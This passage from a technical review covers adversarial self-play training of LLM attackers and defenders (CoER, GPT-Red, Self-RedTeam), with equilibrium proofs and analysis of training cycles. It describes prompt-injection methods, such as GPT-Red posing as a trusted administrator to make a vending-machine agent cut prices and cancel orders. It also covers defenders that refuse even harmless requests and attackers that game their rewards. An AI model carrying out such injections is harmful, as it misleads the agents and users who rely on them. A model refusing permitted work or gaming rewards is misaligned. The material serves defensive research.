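Its first stage prepares the attacker. Two stronger models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Seed2.0, attack the untrained defender, and a program keeps the 3,995 conversations in which an attack succeeded. The attacker learns to imitate every attempt in these conversations, including the failures that came before a success. This should teach it to revise an injection after the agent ignores one.

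The second stage is the attack-defense loop, which trains both sides with reinforcement learning. About a quarter of the training tasks contain no attack. Of the attacked episodes, 40% match the current attacker with the current defender, 50% use a saved earlier version of one side, and 10% use fixed attack templates. Each player also has a second network, called a critic, that estimates the final reward from the conversation so far, so training can give more credit to the actions that changed the likely outcome. Zhang and colleagues compared this method with one that, like ARLAS, has no critic. When both methods trained on fixed templates, the defender with a critic safely completed 46.7% of adaptively attacked tasks, compared with 36.9% for the one without, and each of its training steps took about an eighth of the time. The loop ran on 56 processors.

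In the third stage, the defender from the second stage learns to reproduce the actions of two stronger models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. These teachers carry out the training tasks while attackers saved during the loop try to mislead them. A program keeps only episodes in which the teacher completed the task and the attack failed, and removes those with tool errors or needless repetition. The final set has 5,760 episodes, including 853 with no attack because the teacher never reached the text that the attacker could edit. The defender trains on this set once.

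The next table shows results, in percent, on 1,187 tasks with adaptive attacks and 157 without. The second row comes from a comparison run, separate from the three stages, in which only the defender learned.

| Defender | ASR | Tasks completed safely under attack | Tasks completed without attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 41.3 | 39.6 | 77.9 |
| Trained on fixed templates | 31.0 | 46.7 | 75.6 |
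| After the loop | 25.8 | 54.8 | 79.2 |
| After supervised refinement | 0.2 | 76.2 | 80.5 |

The loop reduced the attack success rate by 15.5 points, but training on fixed templates alone had already reduced it by 10.3. Supervised refinement reduced it by another 25.6 points. Zhang and colleagues repeated the evaluation three times but trained the final defender only once, so the figures don't show how much the outcome would vary across training runs.

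### What the loop contributed and what the teachers contributed

To test whether the drop from 25.8% to 0.2% came mostly from the stronger teachers or whether the loop also mattered, Zhang and colleagues repeated the refinement four times. The defender started as either the untrained model or the one from the loop, and the teachers faced either fixed templates or attackers from the loop while producing their examples. The teachers, the number of examples and the amount of training stayed the same. The table gives the resulting ASR, with the number of successful attacks out of 1,187 in brackets.

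| Defender's starting point | Teachers faced fixed templates | Teachers faced attackers from the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 15.0% (178) | 6.0% (71) |
| Model from the loop | 9.0% (107) | 0.25% (3) |

In the upper left cell, which involves no loop, imitating the teachers alone brought the ASR down from 41.3% to 15.0%. The loop without this last stage reached only 25.8%.

The loop prevented nearly all of the 178 attacks that still succeeded. Using its attackers to challenge the teachers prevented 107, starting from its defender prevented 71, and doing both prevented 175. The share of attacked tasks completed safely rose from 59.0% in the upper left cell to 75.4% in the lower right. The untrained model completed 39.6% safely, so the total gain is about 36 points, with 19 from the teachers and 16 from the loop.

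These figures probably overstate how well the loop works. The attacker in the test also came from the loop, and the defender's teachers faced related attackers, so the defender has an advantage that may not carry over to unrelated ones. When GPT-5.4 wrote the attacks on another benchmark, 14.1% still succeeded against the final defender.

The experiment doesn't show what the loop could do without stronger models, because the attacker had first learned from DeepSeek V4 Pro and Seed2.0. The choice of teachers must also have helped. GLM-5.2 supplied about four fifths of the examples, and when Zhang and colleagues tested it as a defender, only 0.4% of the same attacks succeeded, although the attacker had never trained against it. A company that trains one of the strongest models may have no better model to imitate.

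### GPT-Red: an attacker that can test its attacks

OpenAI's GPT-Red, which Wallace and colleagues described in July 2026, puts most of the effort into the attacker. A single attempt can include many trials, but only the attack that GPT-Red finally submits counts. In each trial, GPT-Red writes an attack to a file and calls a tool that inserts the attack into the defender's task and runs the defender. The tool returns what the defender did, comments from judge models and often the probabilities the defender assigned to its words. GPT-Red can then edit the file and try again, or write a program that generates variations. In one test, it used repeated queries to narrow down a secret PIN.

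This access helps even without training. Wallace and colleagues gave an attacker with fixed weights the same number of queries either as independent attempts or as a sequence in which it could learn from each result. The attacker succeeded more often with the sequence, and the advantage grew with the number of queries. An outside attacker can usually send queries too, but would rarely see the defender's probabilities or full record of actions, so GPT-Red trains under easier conditions in this respect.

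OpenAI adapted the training tasks from ordinary ones in its models' training, including web research, email, coding and computer use through screenshots. The program interrupts the defender at a chosen point and lets the attacker edit what the defender is about to read. In tasks with images, the attacker must submit its attack as a picture, such as a receipt with an instruction printed on it.

An attacker trained only to succeed would learn to break these limits, for example by changing parts of a tool's response that no outsider could reach. Programs and language models therefore check each attack, and invalid ones score zero. The checks may require an attack to match the format of a real tool response or stay below a certain length. In the jailbreak tasks, they also reject requests that already contain the harmful material and only ask for a translation, because the answer would give the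 user no new information.

The rewards in agent tasks are usually asymmetric. The attacker is rewarded for achieving a specific goal, such as having the agent upload a private file, while the defender is rewarded for completing the user's task without following the injection. If the agent ignores the injection but fails the task, neither side succeeds. In direct injections, the rewards are often symmetric, so one side's gain is the other's loss.

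GPT-Red found working attacks against GPT-5.1 in more scenarios from a 2025 red-teaming competition than the human participants had. It also attacked an AI agent that ran a real vending-machine business in OpenAI's office. After practicing on a simulation, GPT-Red got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a costly new item and offer it at the same price, and cancel another customer's order. GPT-Red disguised the attack as a message from a trusted administrator.

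### From controlled self-play to GPT-5.6

The evidence that self-play works better than training against a frozen attacker comes from smaller controlled runs, in which an internal OpenAI model without refusal training attacked a smaller model from the GPT-5 series. The self-play defender outperformed even a defender trained against a frozen attacker that could use the query tool to test and refine its attacks, so the advantage seems to come from the attacker's learning and not only from its extra attempts. But these runs used direct injections, so they are only indirect evidence about agents that read web pages and email.

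GPT-Red started from the weights of GPT-5.5 and trained against a set of earlier OpenAI models, up to and including GPT-5.5. Training against several opponents encouraged it to look for weaknesses particular to each. Wallace and colleagues describe the general method as training attacker and defenders simultaneously, but they don't say in the main text whether these earlier models kept learning during GPT-Red's final run. That run used about as much computation as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on a commercial GPT-5 model. The researchers call it the largest published safety run of its kind but give no absolute figure for the computation.

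OpenAI then had GPT-Red generate a set of injections and mixed them into GPT-5.6's reinforcement learning, alongside many ordinary tasks. Wallace and colleagues measured how often the attacks in their sets worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for evaluation. As in CoER's third stage, a fully trained attacker supplied the training material for another model. But GPT-5.6 learned from rewards for its own responses rather than by copying a teacher's.

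As described, GPT-5.6 learned from a collection of attacks and was not a player in the game that produced GPT-Red. Wallace and colleagues criticize this arrangement elsewhere because models overfit to small collections, though this collection was presumably much larger and more varied than usual. The loop closes only between generations of models. OpenAI has used attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors in training since GPT-5.2, and each more robust model can become an opponent for the next attacker. Each round takes as long as developing a new model, whereas CoDeL completes ten or more rounds in less than a day.

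In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 resisted injections better than the company's earlier models, with an ASR below 4% when GPT-Red attacked it in the competition scenarios. But the earlier models also differ from GPT-5.6 in general abilities and in the rest of their training, and some had already learned from GPT-Red's predecessors. Measuring GPT-Red's contribution would require a second version of GPT-5.6, trained the same way but without GPT-Red's attacks.

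## What an equilibrium would guarantee

Tests of these loops cover only the attacks that someone tried. Liu and colleagues prove that if the attacker and defender in Self-RedTeam reach a Nash equilibrium, the defender responds safely to every possible prompt. Real training only partly meets the proof's assumptions.

### A game with four outcomes

Suppose an attacker can send either a harmful request written as a scene from a novel or a harmless request for a very similar scene. The defender can't tell which one it has received but must still answer or refuse. The table shows the defender's reward, using the values from MAGIC (Wen et al.).

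| | Attacker sends the harmful request | Attacker sends the harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| Defender answers | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| Defender refuses | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's, so the two add up to zero in every cell and the game is zero-sum. In a general-sum game, the total can differ from cell to cell, and an outcome can be bad for both sides.

If the defender always answers, the attacker does best to send the harmful request, and the defender would then rather refuse. If the defender always refuses, the attacker does best to send the harmless request, and the defender would then rather answer. An equilibrium therefore requires both sides to choose at random. Let the defender answer 25% of the time and the attacker send the harmful request 25% of the time. The defender's average reward is then

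- 0.25 × (−1.5) + 0.75 × 1.5 = 0.75 on the harmful request, and
- 0.25 × 1.5 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.75 on the harmless one.

The attacker's average payoff is the same for either request. By the same arithmetic, the defender averages 0.75 whether it answers or refuses. Neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy, so the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

The 0.75 is the value of the game, which is the highest average the defender can guarantee whatever the attacker does, and the lowest average the attacker can hold the defender to. Always refusing would guarantee the defender only 0.5. All equilibria of a zero-sum game have the same value, but in a general-sum game each side's payoff can differ from one equilibrium to another.

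The defender still gives a harmful answer to a quarter of the harmful requests, even though its average reward on them is well above zero.

### The theorem and its proof

In the idealized game of Liu and colleagues, the attacker sends a prompt, the defender reads it and responds, and the judge gives the response a score between −1 and 1. An unsafe response scores −1 and a safe one scores zero or more. The defender tries to raise the average score and the attacker tries to lower it. The theorem is that at any Nash equilibrium, the defender's response to every prompt scores at least zero. The argument has three steps:

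1. Let V be the average score at equilibrium. The defender could switch to refusing every prompt. Liu and colleagues assume that a refusal scores zero, because it is safe but unhelpful, so this switch would bring the average to zero. At equilibrium the defender cannot gain by switching, so V is at least zero.
2. The attacker could switch to sending one particular prompt every time. At equilibrium it cannot gain by switching either, so the defender's score on that prompt is at least V.
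3. The second step works for any prompt. The defender therefore scores at least V, and so at least zero, on all of them.

The guarantee covers even prompts that the attacker never sends. If the defender had a weak spot anywhere, the attacker would gain by exploiting it, and the pair would not be in equilibrium.

A language model samples its responses, so the score on a prompt is an average over many responses. Wen and colleagues object that a guarantee about averages allows individual harmful responses. Suppose V is zero and the attacker never sends a particular prompt. The defender could answer that prompt harmfully half the time, scoring −1, and perfectly the other half, scoring 1. The average would be zero, so the attacker would gain nothing by switching to this prompt, and the strategies would still be in equilibrium.

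The paper's own theorem uses a stricter condition, subgame perfect equilibrium. The defender must give a highest-scoring response to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. Such a response scores at least as high as a refusal, so if refusing never scores below zero, every response the defender might give is safe. The proof uses the defender's reward and nothing about the attacker. In effect, the condition assumes that the defender is already optimal on every prompt, which is what training is supposed to produce.

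### Testing the assumptions

The second step of Liu and colleagues' proof requires an attacker that can send any prompt. But in training, the attacker rewrites a given seed and is usually penalized for moving away from its starting model, so the guarantee does not extend to prompts outside the attacker's reach. Paulus and colleagues note that the penalty keeps attacks close to human-readable text, which excludes the unreadable strings that GCG finds. The theorem also covers only a single prompt and response, not attacks spread over several turns.

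The theorem also depends on the judge, because a response counts as safe if the judge scores it at zero or more. If the judge passes a harmful response, the defender loses nothing by giving it and the attacker gains nothing by eliciting it, so neither has an incentive to expose the mistake. Paulus and colleagues argue that judges that score one response at a time are hard to verify, because safety violations are partly subjective and the scores shift with context. AdvGame's comparisons between two responses may be more reliable, but they only show which response is better and don't provide the zero point that the theorem needs to separate safe from unsafe.

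A refusal can score above zero but must never score below it. Self-RedTeam's practical reward meets this condition if r, the reward for refusing or answering correctly, is no larger than h, the reward for a harmless response. With h = 1 and r = 1.2, refusing a harmless request would score −0.2 and giving a harmful answer to it would score 0.2, so the sign of the score would no longer indicate safety.

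The proof also assumes that the defender can choose any response to each prompt independently of the others. A real model has limited capacity and may confuse two prompts, like the defender in the four-outcome game. *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a defender that has to divide a fixed budget among many kinds of disguise. It finds that if work against one disguise does not help against others, the attacker's success rate at equilibrium approaches 100% as the number of disguises grows.

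Finally, training has to reach the equilibrium, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge is difficult in practice. *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens* (2025) offers a convergence proof for a game between a generator of inputs and a guard model that classifies them. But like the original GAN proof, it applies to direct updates to probability distributions, not to training a network's weights.

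An approximate equilibrium gives a weaker guarantee. If neither side can gain more than ε by switching, the first step gives V ≥ −ε, and the second gives a score of at least −2ε on every prompt. With ε = 0.05, the minimum is −0.1, so the defender could still respond harmfully to some prompt 10% of the time and refuse otherwise. Confirming that ε is this small would require knowing the best possible attack, and an attacker's failure to find a better one does not prove that none exists.

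### A safe defender that is useless

Some requests are so plainly harmful that no response scores higher than a refusal. Suppose the attacker sends one such request every time, and the defender refuses every prompt, including questions about cooking. The defender can't gain by changing its strategy, because a refusal is already the best response to the only prompt it receives. The attacker can't gain either, because any other prompt would also be refused and score zero. The two strategies therefore form a Nash equilibrium in which every response scores exactly zero, as the theorem allows, but the defender is useless because it would refuse harmless requests too.

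More generally, the value of this game is the best score available on the worst prompt, and an equilibrium only requires the defender to match that score on the other prompts. If the best response to the worst prompt scores 0.1, the defender can give a cooking question an answer that also scores 0.1, even if a good answer would score 0.9. A subgame perfect equilibrium rules this out because it requires the best response to the cooking question too.

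A GAN's equilibrium determines far more than Self-RedTeam's, because in the ideal game the generator must reproduce the distribution of the real data exactly. Self-RedTeam has no data to reproduce, and its equilibrium sets a minimum for the defender's scores but leaves open which prompts the attacker sends. The attacker can send the same prompt forever at equilibrium, whereas a GAN generator that produces only a few kinds of output has not reached equilibrium unless the real data are just as uniform.

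### How harmless prompts change the proof

Self-RedTeam's harmless seeds address the problem of the useless defender. Under the rewards from the four-outcome game, a defender that can recognize harmless requests earns 1.5 for answering them and 0.5 for refusing.

When the model cannot tell harmful requests from harmless ones, it has to weigh the risk of answering the harmful ones against the risk of refusing the harmless ones. If a share q of the requests that look alike to it are harmful, answering them all gives an average reward of 1.5 − 3q, and refusing them all gives 0.5 + q. Answering therefore gives the higher average reward when q is below a quarter, even though some of the answers may be harmful.

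The small extra rewards for following the format and preserving the seed's label are not zero-sum. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues treat them as conditions for being included in the game. Both sides must follow the format, the attacker must remain able to write harmless prompts, and the defender must not refuse those prompts. The game between attackers and defenders that meet these conditions is still zero-sum, and they conclude that their theorem applies to it without change.

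However, the original proof breaks these rules by using a defender that refuses everything and an attacker that always sends the same prompt. If that prompt is harmful, the attacker never writes a harmless one. Treating harmful and harmless seeds separately repairs both steps. The attacker can switch to a single harmful prompt on harmful seeds without changing its harmless prompts, and the defender can switch to refusing all harmful prompts without changing its other responses. But this defender has to recognize every harmful prompt, however well disguised, which a defender that refuses everything doesn't need to do. The repaired theorem therefore assumes that the defender could learn to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, which is what training is meant to teach.

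Developers cannot strictly enforce such rules on a neural network, so the program rewards compliance and penalizes violations. Liu and colleagues explain that this approach matches the game with strict rules exactly only as the penalty grows without limit, but a large enough finite penalty keeps the error bounded. As evidence that their penalties are strong enough, they suggest the defender's rate of harmless responses, which settled near 100% during training. But that rate covers only the prompts this attacker sent, while the theorem concerns all prompts.

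### When the rewards are not opposites

Paulus and colleagues argue that attack and defense are not naturally a zero-sum game, because the two sides' aims only partly conflict. They also expect a zero-sum version to end far from its equilibrium in practice, because the attacker can win too easily by getting the defender to produce gibberish.

AdvGame's swapped rewards make the game general-sum. Its judge only compares responses, so the numbers here are just an illustration. Suppose that on a harmful seed the defender earns 1 for deflecting the request, the attacker earns 1 if the defender complies, and each earns zero otherwise. The rewards add up to 1 after a deflection or compliance, but to zero after gibberish. The two sides still have opposing interests when the choice is between deflecting and complying.

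According to Paulus and colleagues, their game has exactly one equilibrium if each side can set the probability of every text separately. This follows from the penalty for moving away from the starting models, which also keeps the attacker sending every prompt its starting model could write, if only rarely. The defender therefore has to respond well to all of them, which rules out the useless defender if answering harmless prompts brings a higher reward.

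The same penalty also keeps some harmful responses in the equilibrium. The best defender gives each response a probability proportional to

p₀ · exp(R/β),

where p₀ is its probability under the starting model, R its reward and β the weight of the penalty. Suppose the starting model complies with a disguised harmful request 70% of the time and deflects it 30% of the time. With AdvGame's β of 0.1 and a reward for deflecting that is higher by 1, the defender at equilibrium still complies about once in 10,000 times. If the reward is higher by only 0.2, which in AdvGame means that the judge prefers the deflection just 55% of the time, the defender complies 24% of the time. The formula also lets the response depend on whether the seed was harmful, but the real defender sees only the rewritten prompt and has to infer this.

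For agents, the game is general-sum because of the user's task. When an attack fails in CoER, the attacker gets 0.05 whether or not the agent completes the task, but the defender gets 1 if the agent completes it and −0.2 if it doesn't. Zhang and colleagues treat the game as general-sum because the two rewards add up to 1.05 in the first case and −0.15 in the second. The defender's penalty for failing a task safely also weakens the guarantee.

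Self-RedTeam's argument, adapted to these rewards, guarantees only that at most 60% of attacks succeed at equilibrium, which is of little practical use. An agent that always gives up averages −0.2, so at equilibrium the defender averages at least that much. If a share a of the attacks succeeds, the defender averages at most (1 − a) − a = 1 − 2a, which it reaches if it completes every task where the attack fails. Since 1 − 2a must be at least −0.2, a is at most 0.6. The attacker's reward rises with its success rate, so no other attacker could exceed 60% against the same defender. Under ARLAS's rewards, the agent gets the same reward for failing safely as for leaking the data, so the same calculation doesn't rule out every attack succeeding.

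## Why the loop may circle instead of settling

The guarantees of a Nash equilibrium apply only if training reaches one. Two players that keep improving against each other can instead cycle, returning to strategies they had abandoned.

### Two attack styles and a narrow defense

Suppose an attacker can either pose as an administrator or hide its instruction in a story. The defense prompt can screen for only one of these styles of attack. It always stops that style and always misses the other. The table shows the ASR for each combination.

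| | Attacker poses as an administrator | Attacker uses a story |
|---|---|---|
| Defense screens for administrators | 0% | 100% |
| Defense screens for stories | 100% | 0% |

If the defense prompt screens for attackers posing as administrators, the attacker does best to switch to a story. The defender then does best to screen for stories, the attacker goes back to posing as an administrator, and the defender returns to its original prompt. These four changes then repeat. Each change improves results against the opponent's latest version, so every round looks like progress.

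The defender may also have a broader prompt that catches 80% of attacks in each style. If it considers only the latest attack, it still won't choose this prompt, because the right narrow prompt stops that attack every time. The cycle therefore continues. But against an equal mix of the two styles, a narrow prompt lets through 50% of attacks and the broad one 20%. A defender that keeps training on both styles therefore adopts the broad prompt, and the attacker no longer gains by switching styles.

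This escape works only if the broad prompt can catch enough of each style. If it caught only 40% of each, it would let through 60% of the mix, which is worse than either narrow prompt. The defender's best option would then be to choose between the narrow prompts at random.

### The same game with gradients

Training with gradients shifts probabilities gradually, but this doesn't end the cycle. Let the attacker pose as an administrator with probability ½ + x, and let the defender screen for administrators with probability ½ + y. An attack succeeds when the two choices differ, so

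ASR = (½ + x)(½ − y) + (½ − x)(½ + y) = ½ − 2xy.

The attacker tries to minimize xy and the defender tries to maximize it. At the equilibrium, x = y = 0, and both sides use their two options equally often. Without the constants, this is the game f(x, y) = xy, the standard example of how gradient training can fail.

The slope of xy is y in the direction of x, and x in the direction of y. If both players take a step of size h at the same time, then

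x_new = x − h·y and y_new = y + h·x.

The squared distance from the equilibrium becomes

(x − hy)² + (y + hx)² = (1 + h²)(x² + y²),

because the terms −2hxy and +2hxy cancel. Every step therefore multiplies the distance by √(1 + h²), whatever the starting point. With h = 0.1, the factor is about 1.005, and after 100 steps the players are 1.01⁵⁰ ≈ 1.64 times as far from the equilibrium as at the start. They have also circled it about one and a half times. Steps a tenth as large cover the same route in 1,000 steps and increase the distance by only 5%, but they never reduce it. (In the attack game, the spiral stops growing when a probability reaches 0 or 1.)

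If the players take turns instead, the defender responds to the attacker's new position:

x_new = x − h·y and y_new = y + h·x_new.

The quantity x² + y² − hxy now stays exactly constant, so the players stay on an ellipse around the equilibrium. If they start at x = 1 and y = 0 with h = 0.1, their distance from the equilibrium stays between 0.976 and 1.026, and they complete a lap about every 63 steps. *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras, 2019) proves that the same contrast holds in a wider class of zero-sum games, where simultaneous steps move away from the equilibrium, while alternating steps stay within bounds and cycle.

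### What GAN research proved

GANs can circle in the same way. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) studies a very small GAN in which every real sample is the number 0. The generator always outputs the number θ, and the discriminator scores a sample s as ψ·s, so each network has only one weight. The equilibrium is θ = ψ = 0.

When θ is away from zero, the discriminator's slope ψ pushes it back. The slope keeps growing until θ reaches zero, so it is steepest there and pushes θ past zero. The discriminator then reverses its slope, and the process repeats. With infinitely small steps, θ² + ψ² never changes, so θ and ψ circle the point where both are zero without getting closer to it. When θ is exactly zero, training does not flatten the slope, because every slope gives the real and generated samples the same score.

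*GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) proposes separate learning rates for the generator and discriminator, usually with the discriminator learning faster. It proves that training then converges to a local Nash equilibrium, where neither network can gain by a small change to its own parameters. The proof assumes that the slower network's learning rate becomes negligible compared with the faster one's, and that the discriminator settles at a local optimum for any fixed generator. With equal time scales, theory guarantees only that training keeps returning to a possibly very large region around the solution. In experiments, separate rates improved GANs on four image datasets and one text dataset.

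The one-weight GAN violates the condition about the discriminator. Unless θ is zero, a steeper slope always scores better, so there is no best slope. Mescheder and colleagues tried two learning rates on this example and found that they did not help.

A gradient penalty did help. It charges the discriminator for scores that change steeply around the samples. In the game xy, the equivalent is to subtract (γ/2)y² from the maximizing player's payoff, which changes its update to

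y_new = y + h(x − γy).

With γ = 1 and h = 0.1, 100 simultaneous steps from x = 1 and y = 0 now reduce the distance to less than 1% of its initial value. For GANs in general, Mescheder and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, such a penalty makes training converge if it starts close enough to the equilibrium, the learning rates are small enough and the generator can reproduce the data. Adding random noise to the samples also stabilizes training.

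Training can produce useful results without converging. The popular method WGAN-GP does not converge on the one-weight GAN, but Mescheder and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have used it successfully.

### Remedies when text blocks the gradient

Separate learning rates are the easiest remedy to apply to attack-defense loops, because they only affect how fast each side changes. The defender can get a higher rate or more updates per turn in a weight-level loop, or more rounds of rewriting in a prompt-level loop. The theorem is harder to apply because it assumes smoothly changing gradients and a defender that settles against every fixed attacker, and a loop that rewrites prompts follows no true gradient.

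The gradient penalty has no direct equivalent for prompts, since it measures how the score responds to a tiny change in the sample, and words cannot change by tiny amounts. But in the game xy, the penalty dampens cycling by pulling y toward a fixed point. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model also pulls a player toward a fixed point, so it may dampen cycling too.

A penalty that pulls toward the starting model stops the circling, but it also moves the point where training settles, because the starting model is usually not the equilibrium. In the xy game, if the penalty pulls y toward 1 instead of 0, with γ = 0.5, training settles at x = −0.5 and y = 0 instead of at the equilibrium, x = 0 and y = 0.

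Randomly rewording attacks would be roughly equivalent to adding noise to samples, but the GAN proofs do not cover rewording because they concern noise added to numbers.

### Rotation, forgetting and rock-paper-scissors

Loops can return to old attacks for different reasons, and the right remedy depends on the reason.

The players circle because of the way they learn. Suppose one player chooses x to minimize xy and the other chooses y to maximize it. Neither would lose anything by staying at the equilibrium, where x and y are both zero, but from any other point the gradient leads them around it. Smaller steps, alternating turns or a penalty can reduce the problem without changing the game.

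The loop may circle because the defending model forgets. It may have enough capacity to resist both styles of attack, but training on the newer one can overwrite what it learned about the other. Mixing old attacks back into the training should fix this.

Some games have a rock-paper-scissors structure, in which every available strategy loses to some other strategy. The two narrow prompts form such a game. If no single prompt stops both attack styles, training on old attacks can't produce one, and the defender has to randomize or gain capacity.

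A researcher can start to tell these causes apart by training a new defender on all the saved attacks at once. If it resists them all, a suitable defense exists, so the loop was probably rotating or forgetting. The researcher can distinguish those two by freezing the attacker and continuing to train the defender on only the newest attacks. Rotation should then stop, because it requires both players to keep changing, but forgetting can continue.

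Forgetting can affect the attacker too. *DARWIN* (2026) warns that repeatedly fine-tuning an attacking model may make it forget strategies that used to work. Instead of training weights, its own attacker keeps a written pool of strategies, adding effective ones and removing duplicates. With this pool, its attacks succeeded over 92% of the time against the released defenders from MAGIC and Lifelong Safety Alignment. This shows that those defenders are vulnerable to a new attacker, but not that the attackers they trained with had forgotten anything.

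### Averaging over past play

Players that circle forever can still have an average position close to the equilibrium. In the alternating version of xy, each step adds h·x_new to y. The average of x over T steps is therefore

(y_T − y_0) / (hT),

where y_0 is the first value of y and y_T the last. In the example above, y never moves more than about 1 from its starting value of zero. After 1,000 steps, the average of x is thus within about 0.01 of the equilibrium, although x itself still swings between about −1 and 1. *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (2025) extends this result to a broader class of games, using the average position as the algorithm's output. Averaging does not rescue simultaneous steps of a fixed size, because y_T then grows faster than T.

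In fictitious play, each player gives its best reply to the opponent's average behavior over all past rounds instead of to the latest move. If the defender has only the two narrow prompts, both sides keep changing their choices, but each choice's share of past rounds approaches one half. If the broad prompt is also available, the defender adopts it as soon as each attack style makes up more than 20% of past attacks.

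Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, describe a more general method called policy-space response oracles. It works as follows:

1. The program plays each side's saved strategies against all of the other side's and records the average results in a table.
2. From this table, it calculates how often each side should use each saved strategy.
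3. It trains a new strategy for each side by reinforcement learning, against opponents drawn with those frequencies.
4. It adds the new strategies to the saved ones and starts again.

The rule in step 2 determines the kind of training. Always choosing the newest strategy produces the best-reply cycle, and choosing all saved strategies equally often gives fictitious play. If the program uses the equilibrium of the table and the new strategies are exact best replies, the method is guaranteed to find an equilibrium in two-player games with finitely many strategies. In the worst case, it has to discover every strategy first, as in rock-paper-scissors, where the equilibrium uses each move a third of the time. There are far too many possible text attacks for this guarantee to help in practice. Lanctot and colleagues also warn that a player trained only against the equilibrium mix may do badly against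 opponents outside it, so they give every saved strategy a minimum probability.

In security, a random mix of defenders is weaker than its average block rate suggests, because attackers can retry. Choosing between the two narrow prompts at random for each message stops half of all attacks, but an attacker who sends the same attack five times has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.5⁵). Training one defender against a mix of attackers is better, if a single defender can learn to resist them all.

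In practice, this means keeping historical opponents, which are saved earlier versions of each player. ARLAS keeps all earlier attackers, while CoER keeps at most four versions of each side at a time. Zhang and colleagues explain that CoER saves a version every 10 updates and considers changing the selection every 20. A new version must first complete at least 32 scored episodes in each of the seven kinds of tool environment, and CoER then favors versions with high average rewards. This avoids testing every attacker against every defender, which would take 400 pairings for 20 versions of each side. However, a version's average also depends on how strong its opponents happened to be.

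### How much historical opponents helped

Training against historical opponents had a small benefit in CoER. When Zhang and colleagues trained both sides without historical opponents, adaptive attacks in their test succeeded 28.1% of the time, compared with 25.8% when both sides trained with them. The share of attacked tasks that the agent completed safely rose from 52.9% to 54.8%. These figures are averages over three evaluations of the agent before the final supervised stage.

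Zhang and colleagues also ran a single evaluation of versions that gave historical opponents to only one side. The middle column of the table shows how often the same attacker succeeded against each defender, with the number of successes out of 1,187 in brackets. The last column shows how often each trained attacker succeeded against the original, untrained agent.

| Who trained against historical opponents | ASR against the trained defender | Trained attacker's ASR against the original agent |
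|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 28.5% (338) | 57.4% |
| Defender only | 28.0% (332) | 58.2% |
| Attacker only | 27.5% (327) | 63.1% |
| Both sides | 26.4% (313) | 65.7% |

Training the defender against old attackers is the most direct way to reduce its forgetting, but on its own it prevented only 6 of the 338 successful attacks. Training the attacker against old defenders had a clearer effect, raising the attacker's success rate against the original agent by almost six points. The main benefit of old opponents in CoER may therefore have been a stronger attacker. Zhang and colleagues trained each version only once and treat the differences as descriptive.

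The experiment provides little evidence about whether the loop cycles without historical opponents. The common attacker came from the run with historical opponents on both sides, so the test measures resistance to that run's later attacks. A defender that had lost its resistance to the early attacks could still do well on it. The test may also have favored that run's own defender.

### Comparing saved versions

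A falling attack success rate is only weak evidence against cycling. In CoDeL, the rate fell unevenly from 29.4% to 3.2% over ten rounds. When Yang and colleagues ran the training against a frozen set of attacks, it fell from 40.4% to 4.5% within three rounds. The slower decline with the changing attacker suggests that it kept finding new weaknesses. But each round measured only that round's attacks, so the figures would not show whether the defender had become vulnerable to earlier ones.

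*CHASE* (2026) tested its defender on the same five held-out attack methods after each of three training cycles. The responses' average harmfulness score fell from 0.272 to 0.162 and then to 0.115, which the paper describes as convergence with diminishing returns. Three measurements are too few to distinguish convergence from the first part of a long cycle.

A better test is to save versions of the attacker and defender throughout training and try every attacker against every defender. If progress lasts, later attackers should outperform earlier ones against all the defenders. If the loop cycles, an old attacker that had stopped working should work again against a later defender.

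Wallace and colleagues made this comparison for a self-play run at OpenAI and found that later attackers were "nearly monotonically better" at breaking all versions of the defender. The attacker's success rate dipped during self-play whenever the defender learned to stop a strategy, and then the attacker found another. A cycle could also produce such dips, but the comparison suggests that the attacker was moving on to stronger attacks rather than returning to old ones.

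This result is evidence against cycling in that run, which used only direct injections. It doesn't show that training was close to an equilibrium, or that a longer run would never cycle. The ranking of attackers also doesn't show whether the defender forgot anything, because a late defender could have become more vulnerable to early attackers while still being even more vulnerable to late ones.

*The Web Doesn't Sit Still* (2026), a study of attacks on search agents, found a similar order over only three rounds. The third-round attacker reduced the agent's accuracy more than the first-round attacker did against every round's defender.

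*DACE* (2026) provides more direct evidence about forgetting. Attackers from later rounds succeeded more often against every defender, and defenders from later rounds resisted every attacker better. Attackers from earlier rounds succeeded at most 1.88% of the time against later defenders. The loop replays old attack strategies from a pool, so these results show that defenders can keep resisting old attacks with replay, but not how much they would forget without it.

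The order was less clear in *FORK* (2026), which alternated four updates of an attacker with four updates of a guardrail. The attacker's third version was the strongest against the original guardrail and its first two updates, but its second version did best against the guardrail's third update, ahead of both newer ones. A cycle would produce this kind of return to an older attacker, but the evidence is weak. The comparison used 65 cases from the training data, and where *FORK* reports a new attacker's gain over its predecessor, the difference is only one to three cases. The guardrail did improve overall, as the ASR averaged over all versions of the attacker fell from 51.0% for the original guardrail to 36.5% after one update and 32.7% after two.

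## Collapse of the attacker, the defender or the judge

Besides cycling, a training loop can get stuck with an attacker that repeats one trick, a defender that refuses too much, or a judge whose mistakes determine the winner. The attack success rate alone often doesn't reveal these problems.

### Why one attack is enough

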